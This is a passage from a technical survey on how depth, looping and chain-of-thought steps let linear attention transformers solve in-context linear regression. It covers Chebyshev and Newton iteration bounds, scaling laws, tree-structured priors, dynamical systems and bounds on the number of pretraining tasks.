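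Larger weights don't help because they change only the polynomial's coefficients, and the Chebyshev bound holds for all coefficients. Softmax heads are different, since an opposite pair can come arbitrarily close to a gradient step if its output weights are large enough. The proof has one head per layer, but extra heads don't help either because they only add polynomials of the same degree.

### Chebyshev iteration

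The polynomial in the lower bound also provides an algorithm. In a direction where the inputs have variance s, a gradient step of size η multiplies the error by 1 − ηs, so L steps of different sizes multiply it by a polynomial whose zeros are the inverse step sizes. Chebyshev iteration places these zeros at

θᵢ = (α + β)/2 + ((β − α)/2) cos((2i − 1)π/(2L)), for i = 1, …, L,

and layer i takes a step of size 1/θᵢ. The result is exactly the optimal polynomial, so no input-preserving network can have a lower worst-case error. Gatmiry and colleagues state the depth as O(√κ log(1/ε)) for an error of at most ε‖w*‖‖x_q‖. Each layer has one linear head and the minimum width of d + 1. The parameter norm is at most 1 + 1/α, so for a fixed β it can grow in proportion to κ.

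For example, let α = 0.1, β = 1 and L = 3. The step sizes are 1.06, 1.82 and 6.24, and after all three steps the error is at most 27.5 per cent of its starting value. With three steps of the best constant size, 1.82, the bound is 55 per cent. The longest step on its own would multiply the error by −5.2 in a direction with variance 1, and the final error there is small only because the other two steps have already reduced it.

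| Layers for a relative error of 0.001 | κ = 10 | κ = 100 | κ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with the best constant step | 35 | 346 | 3,454 |
| Chebyshev iteration (optimal for input-preserving attention) | 12 | 38 | 121 |
| Newton's iteration, starting from a multiple of I | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Lower bound for unrestricted linear attention | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the running example with 40 examples, where κ is about 34, Chebyshev iteration needs 22 layers for this accuracy.

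Newton's iteration matches the log κ bound up to a constant factor. In the construction by Fu and colleagues, the iteration layers all have the same weights, so the network is a looped transformer with eight extra layers.

Trained linear attention can also reach the logarithmic rate. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) trained linear attention to fill in the missing block of a low-rank matrix. Regression is the special case in which the missing block is a single label. Reducing the number of heads per layer from eight to one had little effect on the error, and the remaining weights were almost diagonal. Each layer took a gradient step and also updated the inputs in a way that reduced κ, like the modified gradient descent in the previous section.

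Lutz and colleagues prove that this rule needs O(log κ + log log(1/ε)) layers. The proof uses smaller constants than the trained network, so it doesn't directly apply to the learned weights. The rule also depends on the scale of the data, because the weights contain the largest matrix norm typically seen in training.

### Networks and tasks outside the proof

The scaling argument works even when every covariance is a multiple of the identity, sI. Least squares is then a single gradient step of size 1/s, and the only difficulty is finding 1/s. Linear attention can't divide, so it has to approximate 1/s with a polynomial. Layer normalisation can divide, as in Hagiwara's two-layer network for one input variable. A lower bound for models with layer normalisation would therefore need a harder family of tasks.

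The proof does not cover softmax attention, which also divides and whose exponentials are not polynomials in γ. It also excludes MLPs and ReLU attention with a constant row in the prompt, as in the construction of Bai and colleagues, because their cut-offs can depend on the scale. Softmax models may still use a similar strategy. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026) report in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* that a softmax transformer trained to solve linear systems also improves the conditioning of the matrix. They developed this into a standalone algorithm and proved that an idealised version reaches any fixed condition number with only logarithmic dependence on the initial one.

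Noise makes high accuracy less important. In the running example with 400 examples, κ is about 2.5, and two Chebyshev layers bring the prediction within about 10 per cent of least squares, relative to the length of the least-squares weight vector. That difference is slightly smaller than the typical statistical error of √(dσ²/N) = 0.112. The scaling argument doesn't directly apply to ridge regression with a fixed penalty, because ridge predictions change when we rescale the data.

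The bounds concern the worst prompt in the range, and a network that fails on a few prompts may still have a low average error. Gatmiry and colleagues show that if the degree is at most √κ/6, the relative error stays above one eighth on a whole interval of scales. The interval's length is at least (β − α)/(64L²), which for ten layers is 1/6,400 of the range. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) studies the average error and finds that depth helps even with unlimited examples if the covariance is randomly rotated in each prompt.

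### How separate layer weights can fail

Chebyshev iteration needs different weights in every layer, but a network with that freedom can also memorise its training covariances. Gatmiry and colleagues construct a training distribution with only L covariance matrices, one for each layer. Layer t uses the inverse of the t-th matrix as its preconditioner, so it exactly solves every prompt that has that covariance. Later layers leave the error at zero, so the training loss is zero.

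In the construction, L − 1 of the training covariances have eigenvalues between α and 2α, and the last is βI. If a test prompt has eigenvalues between 8α and β/2, each of the first L − 1 layers overshoots so far that it multiplies the error by at least 3. The last layer then removes at most half of the remaining error. With 12 layers, the squared error on such a prompt is almost eight billion times that of always predicting zero. Replacing one training prompt in eight billion with such a prompt is enough to raise the average loss to that of always predicting zero.

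Gatmiry and colleagues describe this as failure after a shift that is exponentially small in depth, measured by Wasserstein distance (the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves). The shift is small because few prompts change, but those prompts lie in a part of the range that the training data missed. A network with the Chebyshev weights would handle them, so depth alone doesn't cause the failure. The theorem shows that low training loss does not guarantee such weights.

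A looped transformer can't give each covariance its own layer. If training includes inputs with variance β, the shared step size can't be much larger than 2/β, or repeated steps would make the error explode. Smaller variances are then safe too. The formal condition is that, in every direction, at least a fraction ε of the training prompts have a variance of at least (1 − δ)β. Under this condition, Gatmiry and colleagues bound the loss of the best looped network on any distribution whose eigenvalues lie between α and slightly below (1 − δ)β. The loss is at most the larger of a chosen tolerance and

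d(1 − 1/κ)^(2L).

(The proof supports only the larger of the two, although the printed theorem gives the smaller.) The margin at the upper end of the range shrinks as the number of loops grows.

This robustness requires more layers, since the expression is small only when L is of order κ. For κ = 100, the guarantee requires 230 loops to reduce the loss to one per cent of the loss from always predicting zero, whereas Chebyshev iteration needs 15 layers. Gatmiry and colleagues argue that looped transformers are both robust and as expressive as ordinary ones, but their robustness theorem covers input-preserving layers, while the log κ depth comes from Newton's iteration. A looped transformer can also work with √κ layers if its columns can store the previous estimate, as in the accelerated construction of Lin and colleagues, which uses the same weights in every step.

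The experiments used input-preserving linear attention with d = 10, 20 examples and covariances of the form sI. In one experiment, s ranged from 1 to κ, for κ = 2, 4 or 8. Larger ranges needed more layers, and L loops performed about as well as L separate layers. These values of κ are too close together to show whether the number of layers needed grows like √κ or log κ. In another experiment, training used 2, 5 or 9 evenly spaced values of s between 1 and 8, and testing used values up to 0.5 away from those. The looped model was more robust in every case, particularly with only two training values. No prompt in these experiments had a covariance with unequal eigenvalues, except through sampling variation.

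### Stopping early

Some prompts need fewer layers than others, and a network could save computation by stopping once its prediction is accurate enough. The label row makes this possible. With suitable weights, it holds the residuals r of the examples after each input-preserving layer. If X is the matrix of inputs, the error in the query's prediction is at most

‖r‖ · √(x_qᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x_q).

Gatmiry and colleagues propose stopping once the residuals are small enough to bring this product below the permitted error. (Their theorem prints XᵀX in place of its inverse, but the proof uses the inverse.) In the running example with 40 examples, the square root is typically about 1.03. Computing it exactly would require the inverse, which the layers are designed to avoid computing, but ‖x_q‖/√(Nα) is an upper bound. The rule works for any preconditioners, provided the labels have no noise. With noisy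 labels, the residuals never reach zero, however accurate the estimate of w* becomes.

Early stopping works best if every layer improves the prediction. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that if the loss of an input-preserving linear network is monotonic in depth for every covariance, all layers must have the same weights. If the inputs vary in only one direction, a layer reduces the error when the product of its step size and the variance is below 2, and increases it when the product is above 2. If two layers have different step sizes in that direction, then for some variance one product is below 2 and the other is above it, so the loss falls at one layer and rises at the other. A looped network's loss is eventually monotonic for every covariance, but it can keep rising if the variance is too large for the step size.

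### Training a looped transformer

In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) studied whether training finds a useful loop, using input-preserving linear attention and noiseless Gaussian tasks with a fixed covariance Σ. They prove that, with L loops and long enough prompts, the network with the lowest expected loss takes L preconditioned gradient steps, with a preconditioner close to Σ⁻¹. For Σ = I, they also prove that gradient flow on the preconditioner reaches a loss close to the minimum, even though the loss isn't convex, because the gradient can't become small until the loss is small.

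The required prompt length grows exponentially with the number of loops. The condition is N ≥ 64L²d⁴16^L, or about ten billion examples for two loops in 20 dimensions. With that many examples, a single gradient step would already be almost exact. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, point out that the upper bound on the looped network's loss is in fact worse than the known loss of one step. Their sharper analysis needs only slightly more than d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and about log d loops. Gradient flow can then bring the loss down to the order of

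(L²d log²d / N)^L,

so additional loops do help when the prompt is long enough for the bracket to be small. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) also avoids exponentially long prompts, for explicit weights rather than trained ones. Its looped network has an error proportional to exp(−T/(2κ)) after T steps on well-conditioned examples.

Gatmiry and colleagues found in experiments with d = 10 that one layer looped L times performed about as well as L separate layers. Networks trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops at test time, including on a new covariance. This suggests that they had learned a repeatable step rather than a computation tailored to a fixed depth. In theory, the learned step works for any sample covariance between ζΣ and (2 − ζ)Σ with 0 < ζ < 1, and each loop multiplies the error by roughly 1 − ζ.

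### Written estimates in place of layers

Language models can also compute in several steps by writing out intermediate results, which is called chain of thought. Huang and colleagues apply this to regression with a single linear attention layer, which must output w* itself rather than the label of a query. The prompt ends with a column that contains an initial weight estimate, w = 0. The layer computes a new estimate, appends it as another column, and processes the longer prompt.

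The scores and values are computed as in the construction of Bai and colleagues, so each new column holds the estimate after one more gradient step. The columns holding earlier estimates have zeros in their input rows, so they add nothing to the sum. The layer needs one head and a width of 2d + 2.

With noiseless standard Gaussian data, a single pass can do no better than the best single gradient step, whose excess risk was about 0.34 with 40 examples in 20 dimensions. With about log d written steps, the error becomes polynomially small in d if N exceeds d by a large enough logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient flow finds weights that achieve this from a suitable initialisation, with one weight held fixed. However, the training data show the model the algorithm it has to learn, because they contain the correct gradient-descent estimate at every step.

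At test time the model continues from its own estimates, so errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that these errors stay bounded, even for a new covariance, if its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2/η with some margin at both ends. In experiments with d = 10 and 20 examples, the loss was close to zero with 10 written steps and kept falling up to 40 steps. Label noise can also cause overfitting. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Test-Time Computing* (2025) bounds the excess risk with noisy labels and finds that averaging several randomised chains of steps can prevent overfitting.

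A model can also learn a faster algorithm than the one in its training data. Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, first trained the same kind of layer on gradient-descent steps and then trained every written estimate to match w*. Training on w* from the start was unstable. The two-stage model closely matched the Heavy-Ball method, which adds a multiple of the previous change to each gradient step. The earlier estimates are already in the prompt, so attention can use them without extra rows for storage. Without a position code for each step, the model was no faster than gradient descent.

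In the limit of high dimension with N = 2d, as in the experiments, the best Heavy-Ball coefficients halve the squared error with each step, while gradient descent with the experiments' step size of 0.5 eventually reduces it by only about 8 per cent per step. The experiments used 24 steps in 12 and 16 dimensions. The theorem covers far fewer steps, because the number it covers grows only as (log d)^(1/4), which is below 2 even for a million dimensions, ignoring constants.

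Writing out the estimates step by step reduces the number of weights the model has to store, but the √κ bound still applies to the number of steps in this setting. Cai and Cao prove that, throughout the training they study, the t-th estimate is a polynomial of degree at most t in the sample covariance, multiplied by w*. The Chebyshev argument therefore applies to written steps as it does to input-preserving layers.

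## How depth changes the average error of trained linear attention

The lower bounds in the previous section concern the worst prompt in a range of covariances. Training minimises the average error, which a few layers can make much lower than those bounds suggest. Bordelon and colleagues calculate this average error for linear attention of any depth, in a limit where d, N and the number of prompts in a training batch all grow in proportion.

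### Reducing the network to one matrix

Their network has input-preserving attention without MLPs, masks the query, and uses the same weights in every layer. What a layer does then depends only on a d × d matrix Γ, which combines its query, key and value weights. If rᵢ is the residual of example i, each layer changes it by

−(1/(LN)) Σⱼ ⟨xᵢ, Γxⱼ⟩ rⱼ,

which is a gradient step with the preconditioner Γ/L. After L layers and without label noise, the error in the weight estimate ŵ is

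w* − ŵ = (I − ΓΣ̂/L)^L w*.

Label noise adds a second term. The average error depends only on Γ and on how the sample covariance Σ̂ varies between prompts, so Bordelon and colleagues can follow training by following Γ. They compare three kinds of data:

| Input covariance | Γ after training on long noiseless prompts | Error with unlimited noiseless examples |
|---|---|---|
| identity in every task | LI | zero at any depth |
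| the same matrix Σ in every task | LΣ⁻¹ | zero at any depth |
| Σ rotated at random in each task | a multiple of the identity | falls as depth increases |

### Isotropic inputs

When the covariance is the identity, all directions are equivalent, so Γ stays a multiple of the identity throughout training. Every layer then takes a plain gradient step of size η, and L layers multiply the squared error in a direction with sample variance s by (1 − ηs)^(2L). Averaging this factor over the Marchenko–Pastur distribution of s gives the excess risk relative to that of always predicting zero.

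For one layer the average is 1 − 2η + η²(1 + d/N), and its minimum is

1/(1 + N/d).

With N = 2d this is 0.333, close to the exact 0.344 found earlier for 40 examples in 20 dimensions. (The first preprint of the paper prints (1 + N/d)⁻² instead. That is the error of the same trained layer when it receives unlimited examples at test time.)

With infinitely many layers, the error disappears in every direction where the examples vary at all. If N is below d, a fraction 1 − N/d of the directions have no sample variance, and no number of layers can recover w* there. The limit is therefore

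max(0, 1 − N/d),

the same as for the shortest least-squares fit.

The integral is also easy to evaluate between these extremes. If all layers share one step size, the best choice is N/(N + d) at every depth. If each layer can have its own step size, the lowest possible error is 1/(1 + N/d + (N/d)² + … + (N/d)^L).

| Noiseless error | N = d/2 | N = d | N = 2d | N = 20d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.048 |
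| 2 layers, equal steps | 0.593 | 0.375 | 0.185 | 0.0044 |
| 4 layers, equal steps | 0.541 | 0.273 | 0.083 | 0.00007 |
| 4 layers, separate steps | 0.516 | 0.200 | 0.032 | 0.000006 |
| Unlimited layers | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bordelon and colleagues conclude that depth helps here only when the prompt length is limited. This is true of the absolute error, since even one layer's error approaches zero as N/d grows. But the proportional reduction in error from adding layers is larger for longer prompts. At N = 20d, four layers with equal steps have an error more than 700 times smaller than that of one layer.

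Label noise makes most of this improvement irrelevant. With the noise of the running example, and the best equal steps for each depth, the limiting excess risks are:

| | N = 40 | N = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.385 | 0.0588 |
| 2 layers | 0.252 | 0.0163 |
| 4 layers | 0.193 | 0.0131 |
| Bayes | 0.175 | 0.0130 |

A four-layer network comes within about 10 per cent of the Bayes risk with 40 examples and within 1 per cent with 400. The worst-case guarantee for the three-head construction required about 160 layers with 40 examples and about 30 with 400. The best step size is slightly smaller with noise than without. The network then stops before it reaches the least-squares solution, which limits overfitting much as a ridge penalty does.

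Real training adds random fluctuations from the choice of prompts in each batch. For one layer, Bordelon and colleagues show that a batch size proportional to the dimension d controls these fluctuations, as long as the learning rate is small compared with the ratio of batch size to d.

### One fixed covariance

If every task has the same covariance Σ, training can store the inverse of Σ in the weights, but this can take a long time. In a deep network, the training time for a direction scales as 1/(ωs³), where s is the variance of the inputs in that direction and ω is the variance of the task weights. In the earlier variant of the running example, where half the directions have variance 1.9 and half have 0.1, the low-variance directions take 19³ (almost 6,900) times as long to learn as the high-variance ones.

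Depth can also amplify the error when the stored inverse no longer matches the inputs. If the input variance in some direction changes to r times its training value, each layer multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − r. At r = 1.5, the error falls to 50 per cent of its initial size after one layer and 6 per cent after four. At r = 3, each layer doubles the size of the error, so the squared error is 4 times that of predicting zero after one layer and 256 times after four.

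### Covariances rotated at random

Now suppose the covariance has the same eigenvalues in every task but randomly rotated eigenvectors. No fixed preconditioner suits all these tasks. Averaged over the rotations, all directions are alike, so Γ again stays a multiple of the identity and the network learns plain gradient descent. Its step size can't be much larger than the highest-variance directions allow, so the low-variance directions converge slowly.

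In the variant with variances 1.9 and 0.1, the error is 0.045 after one layer, 0.039 after two and 0.008 after ten, even with unlimited noiseless examples. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

These figures assume the same step size in every layer. Two layers with step sizes 1/1.9 and 1/0.1 would solve all of these tasks exactly, because the first removes the error in the high-variance directions and the second removes it in the rest. Bordelon and colleagues also consider networks with separate weights in each layer, and show that if all layers start with the same step size, gradient flow keeps the step sizes equal, because exchanging two layers doesn't change the loss.

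But equal step sizes are not a minimum of that loss. If two layers take steps of η + δ and η − δ, together they multiply the error in a direction with variance s by

(1 − ηs)² − δ²s²

instead of (1 − ηs)². For a small δ, this lowers the average error. The symmetric solution is therefore a saddle point, where a slight difference between two layers reduces the loss and so tends to grow. Training from random initial weights, which are never exactly equal, could in principle find the faster solution. It would depend on the eigenvalues seen in training, much like the memorised covariances that Gatmiry and colleagues warn about.

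### A scaling law and the best shape

To predict how large a network should be, Bordelon and colleagues assume that the data follow power laws. The k-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance is proportional to k^(−ν), and the share of the signal outside the top k directions is proportional to k^(−νβ). A larger ν means that the variance falls off faster, and a larger β means that more of the signal lies in directions with high variance. They also limit the hidden width D, so that the network sees only D features of each input. With randomly rotated covariances and no label noise, the error after training time t is approximately

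c₁t^(−β/(2+β)) + c₂D^(−νβ) + c₃L^(−β) + c₄N^(−νβ),

where c₁ to c₄ are constants.

The width and prompt-length terms have the same exponent because the model can learn only roughly the top D directions from D features, or the top N from N examples. The depth term follows from the limit on the step size, which means that after L steps gradient descent has learned only the directions whose variance is at least about 1/L of the largest. These are the top L^(1/ν) directions, and the signal outside them is proportional to L^(−β).

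The training cost is proportional to tN²D²L. For a fixed cost, the error is lowest when all four terms shrink together, which requires

L ∝ D^ν.

For example, when ν = 2 and β = 1, doubling the width calls for 4 times as many layers, twice as many examples per prompt and 64 times the training time. Total compute rises by a factor of 4,096, and the error falls to a quarter of its previous value. Increasing only the width or only the depth eventually stops reducing the error, as the paper's experiments also show.

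The derivation establishes each power law when the other three resources are unlimited. The predicted shape depends on adding the terms together, which is a further approximation, and on every layer taking the same step size. If layer k could instead take a step of 1/λₖ, where λₖ is the k-th eigenvalue, L layers would remove the error in the top L directions and shrink it in the others. With unlimited width and examples, the error would then be at most of order L^(−νβ), and depth would only have to grow in proportion to the width D, rather than as D^ν.

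The training-time exponent also depends on how the model represents its weights. It is β/(2 + β) when the model trains Γ directly, but 5β/(2 + 5β) when it trains the input, query, key and value matrices separately. For β = 1, these are 1/3 and 5/7. The depth exponent is the same in both cases. Bordelon and colleagues also found that depth helped softmax models with separate layers, with or without MLPs, when trained with the Adam optimiser.

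### Choosing what to measure next

In all these cases, depth helps because the network has to correct for a covariance that its weights don't contain. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, by Ravin Raj and Gautam Reddy, identifies a benefit of depth that remains when the covariance is known. The inputs are standard Gaussian and the prompt is very long, but the noise variance σ² grows in proportion to N, so σ²/N stays fixed at τ². The average of yᵢxᵢ is then w* plus Gaussian noise with variance τ² in every coordinate.

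Each attention head in this model passes on one number, a noisy measurement of w* along one direction. A network with L layers and M heads per layer can make LM measurements, and Raj and Reddy compare networks with the same total. A one-layer network has to fix all its directions in advance, but a deeper network can use the results from one layer to set the directions for the next.

If w* has a Gaussian prior, this freedom doesn't help. Measuring a Gaussian vector reduces the uncertainty by an amount that doesn't depend on the result, so the LM directions in which w* varies most are the best choice from the start, and one layer can measure them all. Depth still helps in the running example, which also has a Gaussian prior, because N/d is finite there and the additional layers correct for the difference between the sample covariance and the identity.

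Raj and Reddy designed a prior for which the results do matter. Under this prior, w* is one of 256 weight vectors in 255 dimensions, arranged as a binary tree with eight levels. Each coordinate of w* belongs to one branching point, and each weight vector corresponds to a path from the root to a leaf. Only the eight coordinates on the path are non-zero. The sign of each one determines which branch the path takes next, and the squares of these coordinates halve at each level down the path.

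An adaptive network can measure the root coordinate, use its sign to choose a branch, measure the next coordinate on that branch, and repeat. Without noise, eight measurements identify the path. A single layer has to fix its measurement directions before the path is known. It could measure the coordinates near the root one by one, but covering just three levels takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 heads. Since only one coordinate at each level is non-zero, one head could instead measure the sum of all coordinates at a level. But the sum includes the noise from every coordinate at that level, and the variance of this total noise doubles from one level to the next.

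With τ = 0.1, Raj and Reddy estimate that noise hides the path after about 2.8 levels for these sums and about 5.6 levels for the adaptive strategy. Knowing exactly three levels would leave an error of about 0.12, and knowing five would leave about 0.03. Predicting zero gives an error of 1.

They trained three kinds of network to test the theory, each with eight random initialisations:

- a deep network with one head per layer, in which an MLP reads the earlier measurements and sets the key matrix for the next one
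- a one-layer network with the same total number of heads, also with MLPs
- a one-layer linear attention network without MLPs

With a Gaussian prior, all three networks had about the same error. With the tree prior, the network without MLPs had the error that the theory predicts for measuring the directions of greatest variance, about 0.18 for eight heads. The one-layer network with MLPs did better and matched the best non-adaptive strategy that Raj and Reddy found by numerical search. The deep network beat both once the number of measurements exceeded about three.

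The search covered only a 19-dimensional part of the 255-dimensional space, so it doesn't rule out a better single layer. But its result closely matched that of a trained network that was free to choose any directions, which makes a much better strategy less likely. The deep network also had more MLPs, one per layer, so the comparison controls for the number of measurements but not the amount of computation.

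The deep network still did worse than the simple branch-by-branch strategy. Doubling the prompt length to 1,024 examples or adding layers to the MLPs hardly changed this, which suggests that training didn't find the best available solution.

Raj and Reddy tested whether the network used earlier results to choose later measurements. They recorded the key matrices of an eight-layer network on a prompt from one leaf, then ran the network on a prompt from another leaf, replacing its keys with the recorded ones from a chosen layer onwards. The error rose sharply if the two paths separated near the root and the replacement began in an early layer. It hardly changed if the leaves were close together or the replacement began late. Replacing the keys would have had no effect if the network had made the same measurements for every prompt.

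The errors of standard linear and softmax attention also fell with depth on the tree prior, although they were higher overall. The softmax result is weaker evidence for the theory because a softmax head can return a different number for each query, so the number of heads doesn't limit the information in the same way. Raj and Reddy repeated the key replacement only with linear attention and found a similar pattern.

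The deep network learns something quite different from least squares or ridge regression here. Even with all 255 measurements, least squares would have an error of 255τ² = 2.55, more than twice that of predicting zero. The network succeeds because training has taught it the 256 possible answers and an efficient way to search them. Whether depth helps real models this way depends on whether their tasks have a similar hierarchy.

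### Examples that form a time series

So far the examples in a prompt have been independent. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, study sequences in which each state depends on the one before:

xₜ = Wxₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

The noise ξₜ is Gaussian with variance σ² in each coordinate. The d × d matrix W changes from task to task and has eigenvalues between w_min > 0 and w_max < 1. Each state is the label for the previous state and the input for the next. After N steps, the model must predict Wx_N, the expected next state.

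Cole and colleagues prove that a linear transformer with O(log N) layers can do this with a squared error of order log(N)/N for every such W. Apart from the logarithm, this is the usual rate of least squares. The least-squares prediction is the average of xₜ₊₁xₜᵀ multiplied by S⁻¹x_N, where S is the sample covariance of the states. To find z = S⁻¹x_N, the layers repeat

z ← z − α(Sz − x_N),

which is gradient descent for the linear system Sz = x_N, with a fixed step size α. One final layer multiplies z by the average of xₜ₊₁xₜᵀ. The network has a hidden width of 4d: each column holds the current and previous states and 2d rows of working space.

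The depth grows with log N for the same reason as in Bai and colleagues' guarantee for independent examples, and the bound again leaves its dependence on the condition number implicit. In a long sequence, a direction in which W has eigenvalue w has variance σ²/(1 − w²). If the eigenvalues can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, the variances differ by a factor of up to 5.2. If the upper limit, w_max, is 0.99 instead, the factor is about 50.

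For a single layer, Cole and colleagues prove that some error remains however long the sequence is. They consider one-dimensional systems and linear attention without an MLP, with some of the weights set to zero. In a long sequence, the average of xₜ² approaches s = σ²/(1 − w²), and the average of xₜxₜ₋₁ approaches ws. The layer's prediction then approaches

s(aw + b)x_N,

where a and b depend only on its weights. The correct prediction is wx_N. Setting the two equal gives a cubic equation in w, and at most two of its solutions can be positive, so the layer can't be right for a whole range of w.

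For example, with σ² = 1, a = 0.03 and b = 0.264, the layer is exact for w = 0.3 and w = 0.8. For w = 0.55 it predicts 0.40x_N, and for w = 0.9 it predicts 1.53x_N. The theorem requires the weights to be bounded, but the minimum error doesn't depend on the bound.

Cole and colleagues' explanation suggests that the single linear attention layer fails because the covariance varies between tasks. The layer would need to multiply by 1/s, and s changes with the task because the same w determines both the next state and the variance. They present this as a difference between dependent and independent data, but a single layer fails for the same reason on independent examples whose covariance varies between tasks. Dependence alone would not cause the failure if every task had the same covariance.

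In *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026) study a related problem, where the model sees only noisy one-dimensional observations of a hidden state and predicts the next observation from the latest one. They prove that the best single layer performs one gradient step on the least-squares loss, provided that the matrix governing the hidden state is as likely as its negative. This symmetry plays a similar role to the sign reversal in the proof by Mahankali and colleagues. It excludes the systems that Cole and colleagues study, where all eigenvalues are positive. When the model predicts from several recent observations, Vladarean and colleagues find weights that resemble a generalised conjugate-gradient method, but they don't prove that these are optimal.

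Cole and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of layers could drive the error to zero as N grows. This looks unlikely for linear attention, because recovering w from ws requires dividing by s, and, as in the previous section, a fixed number of layers can only approximate 1/s with a polynomial of limited degree.

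## How many pretraining tasks are needed, and the role of weight norms

Most of the training results so far assume an unlimited supply of prompts. Real training uses a finite number n, and weights that fit those n prompts well may do badly on new ones. To conclude that training finds weights as good as the constructed ones, we need to know how large n has to be.

Bai and colleagues answer this for ReLU transformers. In their setting, every training prompt comes from a fresh task and includes the correct label for its query. They consider all transformers with L layers, at most M heads per layer, hidden width D, at most D′ hidden units per MLP and a parameter norm of at most B. The learned weights are the ones with the lowest average loss on the n prompts. By their Theorem 20, the expected loss of these weights on a new prompt exceeds that of the best transformer in the class by at most the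 order of

B_y² √( (L²(MD² + DD′)ι + log(1/ξ)) / n ), with ι = log(2 + max(B, r, B_y)).

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − ξ. B_y is the largest possible label, and the network clips every column to length r after every layer.

### Why the norm enters only through a logarithm

The proof covers the set of allowed weights with a fine grid and controls the loss at all grid points at once. The logarithm of the number of grid points is the number of weights times the logarithm of how fine the grid has to be. The number of weights is of order L(MD² + DD′). The grid must be finer if small changes in the weights have a larger effect on the output. One layer can magnify a change in its input by a factor of up to (1 + B²)(1 + B³r²). These factors multiply over L layers, so the logarithm of the total is of order Lι. The numerator of the bound is the product of this logarithm and the number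 of weights.

Clipping keeps this logarithm small. An attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, so it can turn columns of length r into columns of length about B³r³. Without clipping, this could happen in every layer, and the logarithm could grow exponentially with depth.

The number of prompts needed for a given accuracy therefore depends much more on depth than on the norm bound. Doubling the depth L quadruples the number of prompts. In the running example with 400 examples, the three-head construction has a norm bound of about 133, and doubling this bound raises the number of prompts by only 14 per cent. In a bound of this form, even the large output weights of an opposite pair of softmax heads would add little to the number of prompts.

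### The number of prompts for least squares

Theorem 21 applies this bound to the gradient-descent construction, which has O(κ log(κN/σ)) layers, three heads per layer, no MLPs, a width of order d and a norm of order √(κd). Suppose all tasks satisfy Assumption A with the same constants, and N is at least of order d. Then the excess risk of the learned transformer is at most of order

√(κ²d²/n) + dσ²/N,

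up to logarithmic factors and a small term for the failure probability ξ. The first term comes from Theorem 20, because L²MD² is of order κ²d². The second is the statistical error of least squares.

The first term stops dominating when

κd/√n ≤ dσ²/N, or √n ≥ κN/σ², or n ≥ κ²N²/σ⁴.

The dimension cancels because both terms are proportional to d. The July 2023 version of the paper gives κ²N/σ² instead, which doesn't follow from its bound. With that many prompts, the first term would be dσ/√N, which is larger than the second by a factor of √N/σ. In the running example, where κ = 1 for the true covariance, the correct condition for 400 examples is n ≥ 2.56 million. The published condition would require only 1,600 prompts, which would make the first term 40 times the second.

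The figure of 2.56 million still leaves out constants and logarithms. If we put the actual construction into Theorem 20 (30 layers, three heads, width 43, labels up to 5) and take the hidden constant to be 1, the bound requires about 10¹⁴ prompts. Garg and colleagues trained their model on 32 million. The theorem proves that a polynomial number of prompts is enough, but it is far too loose to predict the number needed in practice, partly because the first term falls only as 1/√n. If that term fell as κ²d²/n, the condition would be n ≥ κ²dN/σ², or 32,000 prompts here.

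The same method gives bounds for the other constructions. For K possible noise levels, the number of heads M grows in proportion to K and the width D in proportion to dK, so MD² grows as K³d². Going from one noise level to two therefore multiplies the bound on the number of prompts by eight.

Theorem 21 assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss, but this loss isn't convex, and nobody has shown that gradient descent reaches its minimum for a network of this kind. The theorem's guarantee also holds only on average over the training distribution of tasks, whereas the construction works on every task that satisfies the assumptions. If all training tasks have the same input covariance, the minimiser may store that covariance and fail on any other, as a single linear layer does.

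### Fewer tasks for a single layer

For a single linear attention layer, Wu and colleagues obtain a much smaller number. They train the preconditioner A directly, which makes the loss convex, with one step of stochastic gradient descent per prompt and a step size that shrinks over time. Each prompt again has its own task, so n is also the number of tasks. Their Theorem 4.1 bounds how much worse the trained layer is than the best possible one. The bound has a term for the starting point, which shrinks exponentially during training, and a term of order

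(signal variance + σ²) · D_eff/n,

where n stands for n/log n.

The effective dimension D_eff counts the entries of A that the model has to learn. In the eigenvector basis of the input covariance, A has one entry for each pair of directions. An entry counts fully if both directions have enough variance for the training prompts to determine it, and hardly at all otherwise. For inputs with identity covariance, D_eff reaches its maximum of d². If the inputs vary equally in s directions and not at all in the rest, D_eff is at most s², however large d is.

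In this sense, the number of tasks need not grow with the dimension d. For example, if each direction has half the variance of the one before, the excess over the best layer is of order (N² + log² n)/n, which does not depend on d. But the bound in this example depends strongly on prompt length instead. The calculation also assumes that n is much larger than N³, which is 64,000 for 40 examples and 64 million for 400.

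In the running example the covariance is the identity, so D_eff is 400 and the bound is about 500/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. It falls to 0.061, the excess risk of the best layer for 400 examples, at roughly 8,200 prompts. This comparison favours the single layer because the target is the best layer's prediction, not the least-squares prediction. The theorem also doesn't cover training separate query, key and value matrices.

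Wu and colleagues' result that the best layer is nearly Bayes optimal, which limits the signal to a constant multiple of the noise, also requires test prompts to be about as long as the training prompts. On shorter prompts the layer can fall behind ridge regression, depending on the input covariance:

| Variance in direction i | Ridge regression | Linear attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| i^(−a), with a > 1 | N_test^(1/a) / N_test | N_train^(1/a) / N_test |
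| 2^(−i) | log(N_test) / N_test | log(N_train) / N_test |

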